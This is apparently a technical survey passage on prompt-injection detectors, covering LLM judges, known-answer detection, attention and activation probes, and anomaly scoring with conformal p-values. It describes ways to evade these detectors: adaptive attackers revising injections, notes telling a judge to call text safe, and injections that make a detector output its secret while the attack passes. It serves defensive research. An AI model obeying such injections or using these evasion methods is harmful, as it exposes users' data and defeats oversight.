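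The test may overstate how well the judges perform, because the attacks use fictional and academic framing, which the instructions specifically mention. The instructions do seem to matter, since they gave a higher F1 on every model tested than the instructions in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which tell the model to give a verdict directly. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case.

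These instructions could fail on the supplier's email. To avoid false alarms, they require the judge to treat even forcefully worded workflow commands as legitimate, and sending payment records is routine in a finance department. For the judge to catch the fourth paragraph, the developer would have to tell it that the text came from outside the company and that the clerk asked only for a summary.

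Le and colleagues also tried combining judges. If judge *i* gives a score *s*ᵢ, the combined score is

*s* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where the weights *w*ᵢ add up to 1. They chose the weights and threshold on four fifths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this so that every prompt was in the test portion once. The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised it to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. But only four of the ten pairs did better than their better member, and every group of four did worse than the best three of its members. With only 159 attacks, gains of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The application would also have to pay for every call and wait for the slowest judge.

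### Judges and a small detector on real web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a much larger collection, with 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair has a page with an injection and the same page without it, so a detector cannot do well by recognizing a page's subject or layout. Most of the injections come from websites that a deployed browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept these injections unchanged and rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy.

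They gave sixteen models the same instructions and ran them as judges on 9,175 of the pairs. They also trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that outputs a score instead of text. The table shows results for some of the models on two versions of each page, one in HTML and one in Markdown, a simplified text format.

| Detector | HTML: F1 | HTML: harmless pages flagged | Markdown: F1 | Markdown: harmless pages flagged |
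| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 0.983 | 1.4% | 0.933 | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.916 | 14.3% | 0.913 | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.893 | 21.0% | 0.890 | 21.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.882 | 25.3% | 0.895 | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.865 | 4.0% | 0.849 | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.739 | 66.9% | 0.718 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.198 | 1.4% | 0.262 | 6.5% |

The judge with the highest F1, GPT-6 Astra, flagged about one harmless page in seven. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged two thirds of the harmless pages, although it had flagged only 3.6% of the harmless prompts in the Singapore test. The two tests used different instructions and different kinds of text, so a model's results as a judge in one application are weak evidence of how it will do in another. A judge may also refuse to answer, as Claude Fable 5.1 did for 18% of the clean HTML pages and 42% of those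 with an injection.

BrowseSafe-Guard is also much cheaper. It costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor, compared with $19 to $181 for the leading models, and takes between 0.08 and 0.21 seconds per page. Its training uses both pages in a pair. If *f*(*x*⁺) is the detector's score for the page with the injection and *f*(*x*⁻) is the score for the clean copy, Chen and colleagues add this term to the usual classification loss:

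λ × log(1 + e^(*m* − *f*(*x*⁺) + *f*(*x*⁻)))

The term is large when the clean page scores nearly as high as the attacked one, and it shrinks as the gap grows beyond the margin *m*. The constant λ sets the term's weight. Because the two pages differ only in the injection, the detector learns to respond to it.

The comparison favors BrowseSafe-Guard, which was trained on 29,500 other pairs from the same collection, while the judges had only their instructions. BrowseSafe-Guard could do much worse on pages from another source. The collection also favors detectors in general. The researchers used three language models, including GPT-5.5, to decide which production pages contained injections, and kept a page only if at least four of six votes were yes. The test therefore probably contains few injections that such models usually miss.

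### Detecting an injection and obeying it anyway

Fifteen of the models also acted as agents on the same pages. When a model followed an injection, it had flagged that injection as a judge 74% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of the pages, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5.5. A separate call to a judge can therefore be useful even if the judge and the agent are the same model. However, the researchers counted any movement toward the injected instruction as following it and told the agents not to pause for confirmation, so the figures do not measure how often an attack would cause harm.

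Chen and colleagues tried the original injections on 1,024 tasks with each of seven agents, and the injections achieved their full goal at most 4.0% of the time. An automated attacker then revised each failed injection using a record of what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts in total. The success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and at least 79% against the other five agents.

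They repeated this test with BrowseSafe-Guard protecting one of the agents, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The application replaced any flagged page with a notice that it had blocked the page.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original injection succeeds | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
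| Agent completes the task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with the original injections, but the attacker still succeeded on 84% of the tasks after revising the injections. The detector raised the average number of attempts from about 10 to 17, but it would not stop an attacker who can keep trying and see the results. Users might not notice the successful attacks, because the protected agent also completed the user's task in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed something in the application, such as a file or message.

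### Text addressed to the judge

A judge is a language model that processes untrusted text, so an attacker can try to inject instructions into the judge too. *Confidently Wrong* tests this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The judge's score is the probability it assigns to "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a text contains an injection.

The study's hardest attacks were instructions in documents that changed the model's task. The judge separated these attacks from harmless documents much better than two encoders did, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.909, compared with 0.42 for ProtectAI v2 and 0.62 for the larger Prompt Guard 2. But the judge missed 80.5% of these attacks at a threshold set on standalone prompts. That threshold was too strict for documents, since the judge flagged only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Lowering it should let the judge catch more attacks.

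The experiment then added a short note telling the classifier to treat the text as safe to about 210 attacks. Without the note, the judge had caught about 61 of them. With it, the judge missed 31 of those and caught 10 others, so its miss rate rose from 71% to 81%. The note had the opposite effect on the encoders, probably because they classify its commanding language as a sign of an attack. Prompt Guard 2 caught 108 more attacks, ProtectAI v2 caught 104 more, and neither missed any that it had caught before.

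A larger model might resist such a note better, but the experiment covered only one judge. The developer can limit the damage by giving the judge no tools and accepting only a verdict from it, so that an attacker who takes over the judge can change its verdict but can't use it to send email.

### Known-answer detection

Another way to use a model is to give it a trivial task and check whether the untrusted text interferes. In known-answer detection, software generates a random secret, for example seven letters, and tells a detection model to repeat the secret and ignore the text that follows. If the secret is missing from the output, the text has probably distracted the model. With *k* for the secret, *s* for the instruction that contains it, *g* for the detection model and *x* for the text, the rule is

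flag *x* if *k* does not appear in *g*(*s* || *x*)

The method can detect an attack worded unlike anything in the detection model's training data, as long as the model follows the injected instruction. Given the supplier's email, the model might respond to the command to send payment records instead of repeating the secret. But an honest auditor's request for the same records could also be flagged, because the method detects text that the model treats as an instruction, whether or not the writer is hostile.

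A model that resists injection makes a poor detector here, since it will repeat the secret even when the text contains an attack. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, therefore trained the detection model to be easier to hijack. They set this up as a contest between a simulated attacker and the detection model. The attacker looks for a contaminated text *x*′ that maximizes

*A*(*x*′) = −ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* || *x*′)) − α ℓ(*y*, *f*(*t* || *x*′))

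where *f* is the application's model, *t* is the application's instruction and *y* is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ is small when a model's output is close to the desired one. The first term rewards the attacker when the detection model still repeats the secret, and the second when the application's model carries out the injected task. The constant α sets the balance between them.

Training then adjusts the detection model to minimize the attacker's best result, while also making sure that it repeats the secret when the text is clean:

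min over *g* of { average of max *A*(*x*′) + β × average of ℓ(*k*, *g*(*s* || *x*)) over clean texts *x* }

This is a minimax problem because one side minimizes what the other maximizes. Solving it exactly is impractical, so Liu and colleagues alternate between the two sides. In each round, a program searches for a string that makes an injection more effective when placed before it. The program then updates the detection model using the resulting attacks and clean texts.

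In tests on seven kinds of task and nine existing attacks, DataSentinel had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of the injections made with any one attack. Known-answer detection with an ordinary model missed up to 21% and had a false-positive rate of up to 10%. Like PromptLocate, DataSentinel was less effective when the attacker did not need a new instruction, such as when the injected task was the same as the application's. The tests used mostly short texts, such as single sentences and text messages, which may help explain why DataSentinel flagged more than half of the long harmless documents in *LongPIBench*.

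### Why the secret does not stay secret

Known-answer detection assumes that the model will output the secret only if it follows the detection instruction. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* that this assumption is false. The attacker cannot guess the secret, but an injected instruction can refer to the secret without containing it, because both are in the same input.

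This lets an attacker write an injection that tells the detection model to output the secret. The model obeys, so the software finds the secret in the output and passes the text as clean. The application's model then receives the text without the detection instruction and carries out the attacker's real task.

For an attack of this kind, the probability of a miss is

P(miss) = ε₁ + ε₂

where ε₁ is the probability that the detection model follows the detection instruction despite the injection, and ε₂ is the probability that it follows the injection. For an ordinary attack, only ε₁ counts as a miss. Suppose an untrained detection model has ε₁ = 20% and ε₂ = 70%. It misses 20% of ordinary attacks and 90% of attacks that exploit the flaw. If training changes these values to 1% and 98%, the model misses only 1% of ordinary attacks but 99% of those that exploit the flaw. DataSentinel's training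 therefore makes the flaw worse by doing exactly what its designers intended.

Choudhary and colleagues tested the released DataSentinel model on seven kinds of injected task, with 600 texts for each. It detected less than 13% of the attacks for six of the tasks, including about 1.5% for one of them. It detected 53.5% when the injected task was summarization, which its developers had used in training. The attacks succeeded against their target models up to 88% of the time. DataSentinel's training made the model about 1% better at detecting existing attacks and up to 88% worse at detecting the new attack.

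The researchers wrote the attack by hand and did not need the detection model's weights. They assumed that the attacker knows the general form of the detection instruction and controls the entire text, so an attacker who can add only one paragraph to a long document might be less successful. Rewording the instruction might stop a particular attack, but the secret would still be in the same input as the attacker's text. Training on examples of the attack would help only against similar attacks, and the model would have to follow injected instructions except when they concern the secret.

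### Attention Tracker and AlignSentinel

A detector can use signals from inside a language model instead of relying on the model's output. As the model produces each token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much the head draws on that token. Hung and colleagues found in 2025 that an injection makes certain heads shift attention from the original instruction toward the injected one.

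Their detector, Attention Tracker, uses simple synthetic attacks to find these heads. For each new request, it averages the attention that the heads give to the original instruction just before the model starts to respond, and flags the request if the average is below a threshold. Suppose the heads give 60% of their attention to the clerk's request when the email is harmless, but only 20% when it contains the fourth paragraph. A threshold of 40% would separate the two cases.

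Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlignSentinel* that harmless text can also contain instructions. For example, a contract might tell the reader to quote all totals in euros, which would help the assistant summarize it correctly. Their detector therefore classifies text by whether it contains an instruction that conflicts with the task, an instruction that supports it, or no relevant instruction, and treats only the first class as an attack.

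AlignSentinel uses the attention between every token *i* of the untrusted text *x* and every token *j* of the trusted instruction *s*. For each pair, it makes a list *z*ᵢⱼ with one number for each head in each layer. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads gives 1,024 numbers per pair. The simpler version averages these lists,

*z* = (1 / (|*x*| × |*s*|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ

where |*x*| and |*s*| are the numbers of tokens, and a small neural network assigns *z* to one of the three classes. The better version runs each *z*ᵢⱼ through the first layers of the network before averaging, which preserves details that an early average would hide.

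The researchers tested several detectors on simulated agents in eight fields, such as shopping and coding. The table shows averages over the fields, calculated from their published results.

| Detector | Indirect: attacks missed | Indirect: harmless inputs flagged | Direct: attacks missed | Direct: harmless inputs flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlignSentinel, better version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
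| Classifier by Chen, Li and colleagues, trained on the same data | 5% | 1% | 17% | 13% |
| Attention Tracker | 15% | 9% | 80% | 1% |
| DataSentinel | 16% | 14% | 49% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 89% | 0% | 98% | 0% |

AlignSentinel made almost no errors, but a classifier trained on the same data without access to attention also did well on indirect injections. This suggests that the indirect attacks were fairly easy to recognize from examples. The advantage of attention is clearer for direct injections, where the user contradicts a rule set by the developer, so the detector has to compare the two texts.

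GPT-4o wrote all the training and test examples, so they may share a style even though the test agents are different. Fomin's activation classifiers also looked excellent until he tested them on entire datasets excluded from training. Jia and colleagues did test AlignSentinel on IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers. AlignSentinel missed almost none of the conflicting instructions in tool results, but it missed 4% to 10% of those in user messages, depending on the language model. In a short test, optimizing attacks against the detector raised its miss rate slightly and made the attacks much less effective. However, the program had only 50 steps to optimize each attack.

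### Detecting the injection or detecting its effect

An internal signal can show that a text contains an injection, or that the injection is influencing the response. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tests which of the two each of five methods measures. The researchers ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models and used another model to determine which attacks had succeeded. They then compared the scores of successful attacks, and separately those of failed attacks, with the scores of the same 1,000 harmless inputs.

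Attention Tracker is one of the five methods. Two others, PIShield and the exposure probe, are classifiers that use the model's activations just before it responds. PIShield is trained to recognize requests that contain an injection, and the exposure probe is trained to recognize when an agent has just received an injection from a tool. J-lens translates activations into words, which the researchers searched for concepts related to attacks. The role probe adapts the method of Ye and colleagues, and measures how closely the model's representation of the untrusted text resembles its representation of a developer's instructions. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

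| Method | Qwen 3.6: successful attacks | Qwen 3.6: failed attacks | Gemma 4: successful attacks | Gemma 4: failed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting failed attacks, while the other three were better at detecting successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that an obvious injection is easy for the model to recognize and reject, so it leaves a strong sign of its presence but has little influence. A subtler injection may be harder to recognize and more likely to work. Attention Tracker does well on successful attacks because a model has to draw on the injected text to follow it.

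They also report results from *BASIS*, which trained separate probes to detect whether an injection was present and whether it succeeded. The presence probe separated injected from clean text perfectly, but its area under the curve was only 0.707 when it ranked attacks by their likelihood of success. The success probe reached 0.953.

If the supplier's email reached an assistant with PIShield, a low score would be only weak evidence that the email was safe, because PIShield detects successful attacks least well. A company that wants to prevent harm should therefore measure recall on successful attacks separately. Detecting failed attacks is still useful because it can reveal that someone is probing the assistant and might later succeed.

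The results do not prove that attention measures influence, because successful and failed attacks can also differ in wording, length or subject. To get more successful attacks, the researchers replaced some failed ones with stronger versions that all used the same added text. These made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. The pattern appeared on both models, so the replacements are unlikely to explain all of it. But every input clearly marked where the trusted task ended and the outside content began, which is harder to do in a long agent conversation.

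### What access each method needs

| Method | Access to a model | Other requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model judge | Ordinary calls to any capable model | Written instructions |
| Basic known-answer detection | Ordinary calls to any capable model | A new random secret for each check |
| DataSentinel | Weights that the developer can train, or the released detection model | Example tasks, if the developer trains it |
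| Attention Tracker | Attention weights | The position of the trusted instruction and some synthetic attacks |
| AlignSentinel | Attention weights | The position of the trusted instruction and labeled examples of all three classes |
| Activation probes such as PIShield | Activations | Labeled examples |

A company that runs an open model on its own servers can use any of these methods. If it uses a model through a provider's interface, it usually can't see attention weights or activations. It could run a smaller open model beside the assistant and read that model's weights and activations instead. This might reveal that an email contains an injection, but not whether the assistant is about to follow it, since models differ greatly in which injections they follow.

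Internal signals require little extra computation when the application can take them from its own model, because that model has to process the text anyway. Of the five methods that Gupta and Tembey compared, all except J-lens can also give a score before the model starts to respond, in time to block the request. Their version of J-lens also used signals from the response. But internal signals are specific to one model, so a company that replaces its assistant's model would have to choose the attention heads again or retrain the probe, whereas it could keep the same judge.

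## Flagging text that matches nothing known

Text that gets a low attack score from a signature or a classifier may resemble harmless text that the detector's makers collected, or it may resemble nothing they collected. A company may be willing to pass the first kind to the assistant but want to take more care with the second, so it needs three labels: known attack, known harmless and unknown. Anomaly detection identifies unknown text by learning what normal input looks like and flagging input that differs from it.

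### Why two labels are not enough

A two-class classifier has to put every text in one of its classes, because its probabilities for "attack" and "harmless" add up to 1. A typical classifier's score depends on the embedding *h* only through the weighted sum *w* · *h*. If this sum mostly reflects commanding language, an ordinary invoice and a calm passage in a format absent from the training data could get the same low score, even if their embeddings are far apart.

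A score near 0.5 usually means the text lies between the two classes, such as an honest auditor's request for payment records, so it doesn't identify unfamiliar text either. Unfamiliar text can score close to 0, as the confident misses in *Confidently Wrong* showed.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the safety classifier Llama Guard on 100 harmful requests and three disguised versions of each. It flagged 72% of the plain requests but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the disguised versions, with the lowest rate for requests encoded in Base64. It labeled the other 88% of the Base64 requests safe because it had no separate label for unfamiliar text. These requests were jailbreaks, not prompt injections, but an injection detector with only two classes has the same limitation.

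A three-way decision needs two scores: *a*(*x*), which measures how much the text *x* resembles known attacks, and *u*(*x*), which measures how unusual it is for the application. With a threshold for each, the rule is

- known attack, if *a*(*x*) is above its threshold
- unknown, if *a*(*x*) is not above its threshold but *u*(*x*) is
- known harmless, otherwise

The table applies this rule to invented segments from the accounts-payable mailbox. The attack threshold is 0.5, and a segment counts as unusual if at most 0.5% of normal segments are at least as unusual.

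| Segment | Attack score | Normal segments at least as unusual | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greeting | 0.01 | 70% | Known harmless |
| Command to send payment records, already stored | 0.97 | 8% | Known attack |
| Reworded command asking for remittance history | 0.30 | 12% | Known harmless |
| Command in an unfamiliar encoding | 0.10 | 0.1% | Unknown |
| Notice about a new customs form | 0.04 | 0.3% | Unknown |

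The rule catches an encoded command that the attack score missed. But it also flags a genuine customs notice, and it labels the reworded command harmless because its wording resembles ordinary finance mail. The label "known harmless" means only that a message is similar to past mail.

### The precedent in intrusion detection

This idea has a long history in computer security. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed that people who break into a computer system use it abnormally. A program could therefore use the system's records to build a statistical profile of each user's normal activity and raise an alarm when activity departs from it. The program would not need to know which weakness the intruder was exploiting, so in principle it could catch an attack nobody had seen before.

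More than twenty years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why operators of real networks rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, despite extensive research. They argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, and every false alarm takes an analyst's time, because the detector flags activity only as unusual and the analyst has to work out whether it matters. Good test data was also scarce, which made it hard to tell whether a detector worked.

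All these problems apply to text. A finance department's mail changes with its suppliers and the time of year, and a high anomaly score doesn't show what is wrong with a paragraph. Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to keep a detector's scope narrow and to understand what it is actually detecting.

### Scoring how unusual a segment is

The developer first collects normal segments from one application, such as paragraphs from last year's supplier mail, split the same way the detector will split new mail. An encoder turns each segment into an embedding. The detector then scores a new segment by how far its embedding is from the normal ones, a distance that can be measured in several ways.

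**Mahalanobis distance.** This measures the distance from the average normal embedding μ, taking into account how much normal text varies in each direction:

*d*²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the new segment's embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the normal embeddings vary. Suppose normal mail varies independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. A segment 4 units from the average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1 if it lies in the first direction and 4 if it lies in the second. This adjustment can make a large difference. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the embeddings of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts and reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.944 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.733 with ordinary distance.

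A single average poorly represents a mailbox that contains invoices, contracts and delivery notices. *ReMaD* (2026) describes a common variant that calculates a center for each known class and uses the distance to the nearest center.

Averaging can also hide differences within a text. *AP-OOD* (2026) points out that if a text's embedding is the average of its token embeddings, normal and abnormal texts can have the same embedding. In one dimension, a text with token values of 3 and −3 has the same average as a text with two zeros, so no measure of distance between averages can tell them apart.

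A **nearest-neighbor** detector instead measures the distance from a segment to its *k*-th closest normal segment, or the average distance to its *k* closest. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tests this method for recognizing questions outside an assistant's subject area. The method works like a similarity search for known attacks, except that the store contains harmless text and the detector flags segments that match poorly. It doesn't require normal text to cluster around a single average, but searching a large store for every segment can take a lot of computation.

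**Isolation forest.** This method builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature and splits the data at a random value. An unusual point tends to end up alone after only a few splits. If *L* is the average number of splits needed to isolate a point and *c* is the number expected for a typical point, the score is

*u* = 2^(−*L* / *c*)

For trees built from 256 points, *c* is about 10.2. A segment scores 0.76 if it is isolated after an average of 4 splits, and 0.44 if it takes an average of 12.

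### Turning a score into a p-value

A distance of 14 means little until the developer knows what distances normal segments have. The conformal p-value compares the new segment's score *s* with the scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ of *n* normal reference segments:

*p* = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high as *s*) / (*n* + 1)

If four of 999 reference segments score at least as high as the new one, *p* = 5 / 1,000 = 0.005. If the new segment is also normal, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 scores, so it has a 0.5% chance of being in the top five. The probability that the segment is harmless is different from *p* because it also depends on how common attacks are and how they score.

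The developer can split the normal segments into two groups, fitting the scoring method on one and calculating the reference scores on the other. The segments used for fitting should not also supply the reference scores, because they will usually look less unusual than new normal segments.

The p-value limits the false-positive rate only on average over possible reference sets. For one particular set of 999 segments and a threshold of 0.005, the true rate will usually be between about 0.2% and 0.9%.

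The method doesn't require the scores to follow a particular distribution, but it does assume exchangeability, which means that a harmless new segment could swap places with any reference segment without changing the probabilities. This assumption fails if the reference segments come from old suppliers and the new one comes from a supplier with a different style. It can also fail if many reference segments come from the same few emails, since 999 paragraphs from 40 emails provide less information about the next email than 999 paragraphs from 999 emails.

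Even when the assumption holds, the p-value controls only the false alarm rate and doesn't ensure that the detector catches attacks. If the anomaly score were a random number, a threshold of 0.005 would flag only 0.5% of harmless segments and only 0.5% of attacks.

A developer can also use normal traffic to set the threshold for a classifier trained on examples of attacks, as Kale and Vishwanath did for their probes. In applications seen during training, their probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, the share caught depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold.

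### Correcting for many segments

At a threshold of 0.005, a request with 20 harmless segments has a 9.5% chance of at least one false alarm if the segments are independent. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of segments. To keep the chance for the whole request at about 0.5%, the detector would flag a segment only if its p-value were 0.00025 or less. With 999 reference segments, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so the detector could never flag anything. It would need at least 3,999 reference segments to reach 0.00025.

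The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that are harmless. The detector sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *k* × α / *m*

where *p*₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th smallest p-value and α is the chosen limit. It then flags the *k* segments with the smallest p-values. Suppose a request has 20 segments, α is 10%, and the smallest p-values are 0.005, 0.008 and 0.2. The limits for these are 0.005, 0.010 and 0.015, so if the remaining p-values are larger still, the detector flags two segments.

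This procedure can mislead a company that runs it separately on each email. When an email contains no attack, every alarm is false, so limiting the false discovery rate to 10% only limits the chance of an alarm to 10%. A thousand harmless emails could then produce a hundred alarms.

The company could instead pool a day's mail, but this would require far more reference data. Flagging exactly five attacks among 100,000 segments would require p-values of 0.000005 or less, and therefore at least 199,999 reference segments. Pooling would also delay decisions until the end of the day, but the application needs a decision before the assistant processes each email.

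### A conformal test on malicious prompts

*Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) presents a method that doesn't have to set reference data aside. The method trains the scoring model on the reference and test texts together, ignoring their order, and then reuses all the reference texts for comparison.

It measures the evidence against each text with an e-value, a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 for harmless text. If a text's score reaches a cutoff chosen from the data, and *r* of the *n* reference scores also reach it, the e-value is

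*e* = (*n* + 1) / (1 + *r*)

Otherwise it is 0. With 2,000 reference prompts, three of which reach the cutoff, *e* is about 500. A version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values limits the false discovery rate even when the software chooses a different scoring model for each text. With ordinary p-values, choosing models this way can remove that guarantee.

The researchers tested the method on the labeled prompts that Ayub and Majumdar had used to train their classifiers. In each trial, they drew 2,000 harmless prompts as the reference and 100 test prompts, 80 harmless and 20 malicious. The software chose among 12 scoring models, made by combining three encoders with isolation forests of four sizes. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each of four false-discovery limits, from 10% to 40%.

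The method generally found more malicious prompts than methods that set aside some of their reference data, even when those methods used the model that proved best. It performed nearly as well as the full-data approach with its best single model, despite having no advance information about which model that was. The method could help a company with little reference data.

But the test was easier than screening a real mailbox in two ways. The harmless test prompts were drawn at random from the same pool as the reference prompts, so exchangeability held by design. Malicious prompts also made up a fifth of the test, and if attacks were rarer, the same procedure would need much stronger evidence to raise each alarm.

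### Other detectors trained only on normal prompts

In a 2023 experiment, researchers used a language model's internal activity to look for unusual prompts. They ran Pythia, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an injected command to give a wrong answer. They recorded how the probability of each answer changed from layer to layer using a tuned lens, a set of small trained transformations that turn each layer's activations into a prediction of the next token.

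They trained two anomaly detectors on these records, using only normal prompts: an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point lies in a sparser area than its neighbors. For comparison, they applied a variant of Mahalanobis distance to the middle layer's activations. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for five of the tasks, along with the model's accuracy on normal and injected prompts.

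| Task | Accuracy, normal to injected | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BoolQ | 67.1% to 0.0% | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% to 49.1% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% to 31.7% | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% to 24.7% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 95.5% to 62.6% | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

Detection was nearly perfect on some tasks without any examples of attacks, but much weaker on others. The simple distance did about as well as the tuned lens overall. All the attacks used the same sentence, with only the wrong answer changed, and normal prompts within each task had a similar format. The researchers did not add harmless sentences to see whether those would also look unusual.

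Ganguly and colleagues trained T3, a more recent detector, on about 40,000 safe prompts. It runs each new prompt through three encoders and calculates four features from each encoder's output, such as whether the prompt falls within the neighborhood of any safe prompt. A one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal data, then turns these 12 numbers into an anomaly score.

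| Benchmark | Area under the ROC curve | Safe prompts flagged when catching 95% of harmful ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.759 | 68.0% |

The excellent result on OffensEval may reflect differences in style rather than harm. The safe prompts in these tests came from the same collections of chatbot instructions as the training data, while OffensEval consists of social media posts. A detector could separate the two by style and would then flag harmless posts too. Similarly, because T3 learned only from English, its consistent results in more than 14 languages don't show that it can tell harmful from harmless text in those languages.

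Two of T3's four features also depend on the other prompts in the batch. If a batch contains many similar attacks, they are easier to detect because they sit close to one another and away from the safe prompts. A single attack in a day's mail might be harder to detect. Ganguly and colleagues tested T3 on toxicity, hate speech, jailbreaking and unnecessary refusals, but not on prompt injection.

### Unfamiliar text is usually harmless

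Anomaly detection works best if harmless texts cluster tightly and attacks fall outside the cluster. *Guarding LLMs With a Layered Prompt Injection Representation*, by TrendAI, part of the security company Trend Micro, offers some evidence of this pattern. TrendAI reduced each prompt's word frequencies to three numbers using an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it. All three numbers ranged from about 0 to 5 for harmless prompts, but for attacks two reached about 20 and the third about 11.

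The ranges for attacks and harmless prompts overlap, so an attack can still have the same values as a harmless prompt. The attacks also came from a single dataset, and TrendAI suspects they lacked diversity. The finding may not apply to ordinary embeddings, which represent text differently. TrendAI also measured perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and the values for attacks and harmless prompts overlapped almost completely.

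Ganguly and colleagues argue that attacks are unfamiliar by definition, because they have to depart from natural language to exploit a model. This is plausible for encoded commands and strings of characters found by a program. But the supplier's fourth paragraph is a plain command, and its language need not be unusual.

One reported result does support this view. HILL is a jailbreaking method that rewrites harmful requests as innocent-looking questions from a student. T3 caught 95% of these questions while flagging only 4.4% of safe prompts, so an attack that seems ordinary to a person may still be unusual to a detector. However, a single method produced all of the questions, which may have given them a recognizable style.

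Even if attacks do tend to be unusual, most unusual text will be harmless when attacks are rare. The odds that a flagged segment is an attack are

odds after the alarm = odds before × (share of attacks flagged / share of harmless segments flagged)

Suppose a mailbox receives 100,000 segments, ten of which are attacks, and the detector flags 60% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless segments. An alarm multiplies the odds that a segment is an attack by 120, but the detector flags six attacks and about 500 harmless segments, so only about 1% of alarms are correct. If attacks look exactly like normal mail, the detector flags the same share of each, and an alarm provides no evidence of an attack.

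### Narrow applications and open chatbots

The share of harmless text that looks unusual depends on the application. Ganguly and colleagues tried an extreme case in which the normal text was mathematical problems and solutions, and the unfamiliar text covered subjects such as philosophy or cooking. Nearly all the methods they tested did very well, including simple ones that had failed on harmful prompts.

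A mathematics tutor can use this result because it has a reason to decline questions about cooking, whether or not they are attacks, so false alarms do little harm. The accounts-payable assistant also has a narrow purpose, but it has to process whatever suppliers write. It can't refuse an email for mentioning a flood at a warehouse or a new kind of tax.

In an open chatbot, users can legitimately ask about anything, paste in code or switch languages. The reference set would have to cover all of this, and the more varied it is, the more easily an attack can look normal. On a benchmark of safe requests that detectors often mistake for harmful ones, T3 flagged 22% to 25% of safe prompts at 95% recall, depending on the version.

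A narrow application also needs less data to get started. T3's area under the ROC curve approached 0.90 on most benchmarks with about 1,000 safe prompts. But 1,000 prompts are too few to measure a very low false-positive rate.

### The closest thing to a measured "unknown" label

A brief literature search found no system that labels individual segments of a request as unknown and reports how accurate those labels are. The term "anomaly detection" can be misleading. Ahmed and colleagues use it for a classifier in their framework that is trained on both harmless text and attacks. When that classifier gives an input a high score but the input matches no pattern, the framework passes it on with the score attached. This creates a middle category for text that resembles attacks, rather than for text unlike anything known.

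AdaptiveGuard, a detector developed by Yang and colleagues, classifies whole prompts as safe or unsafe and separately flags those that are unlike both classes. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the center of each class and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold.

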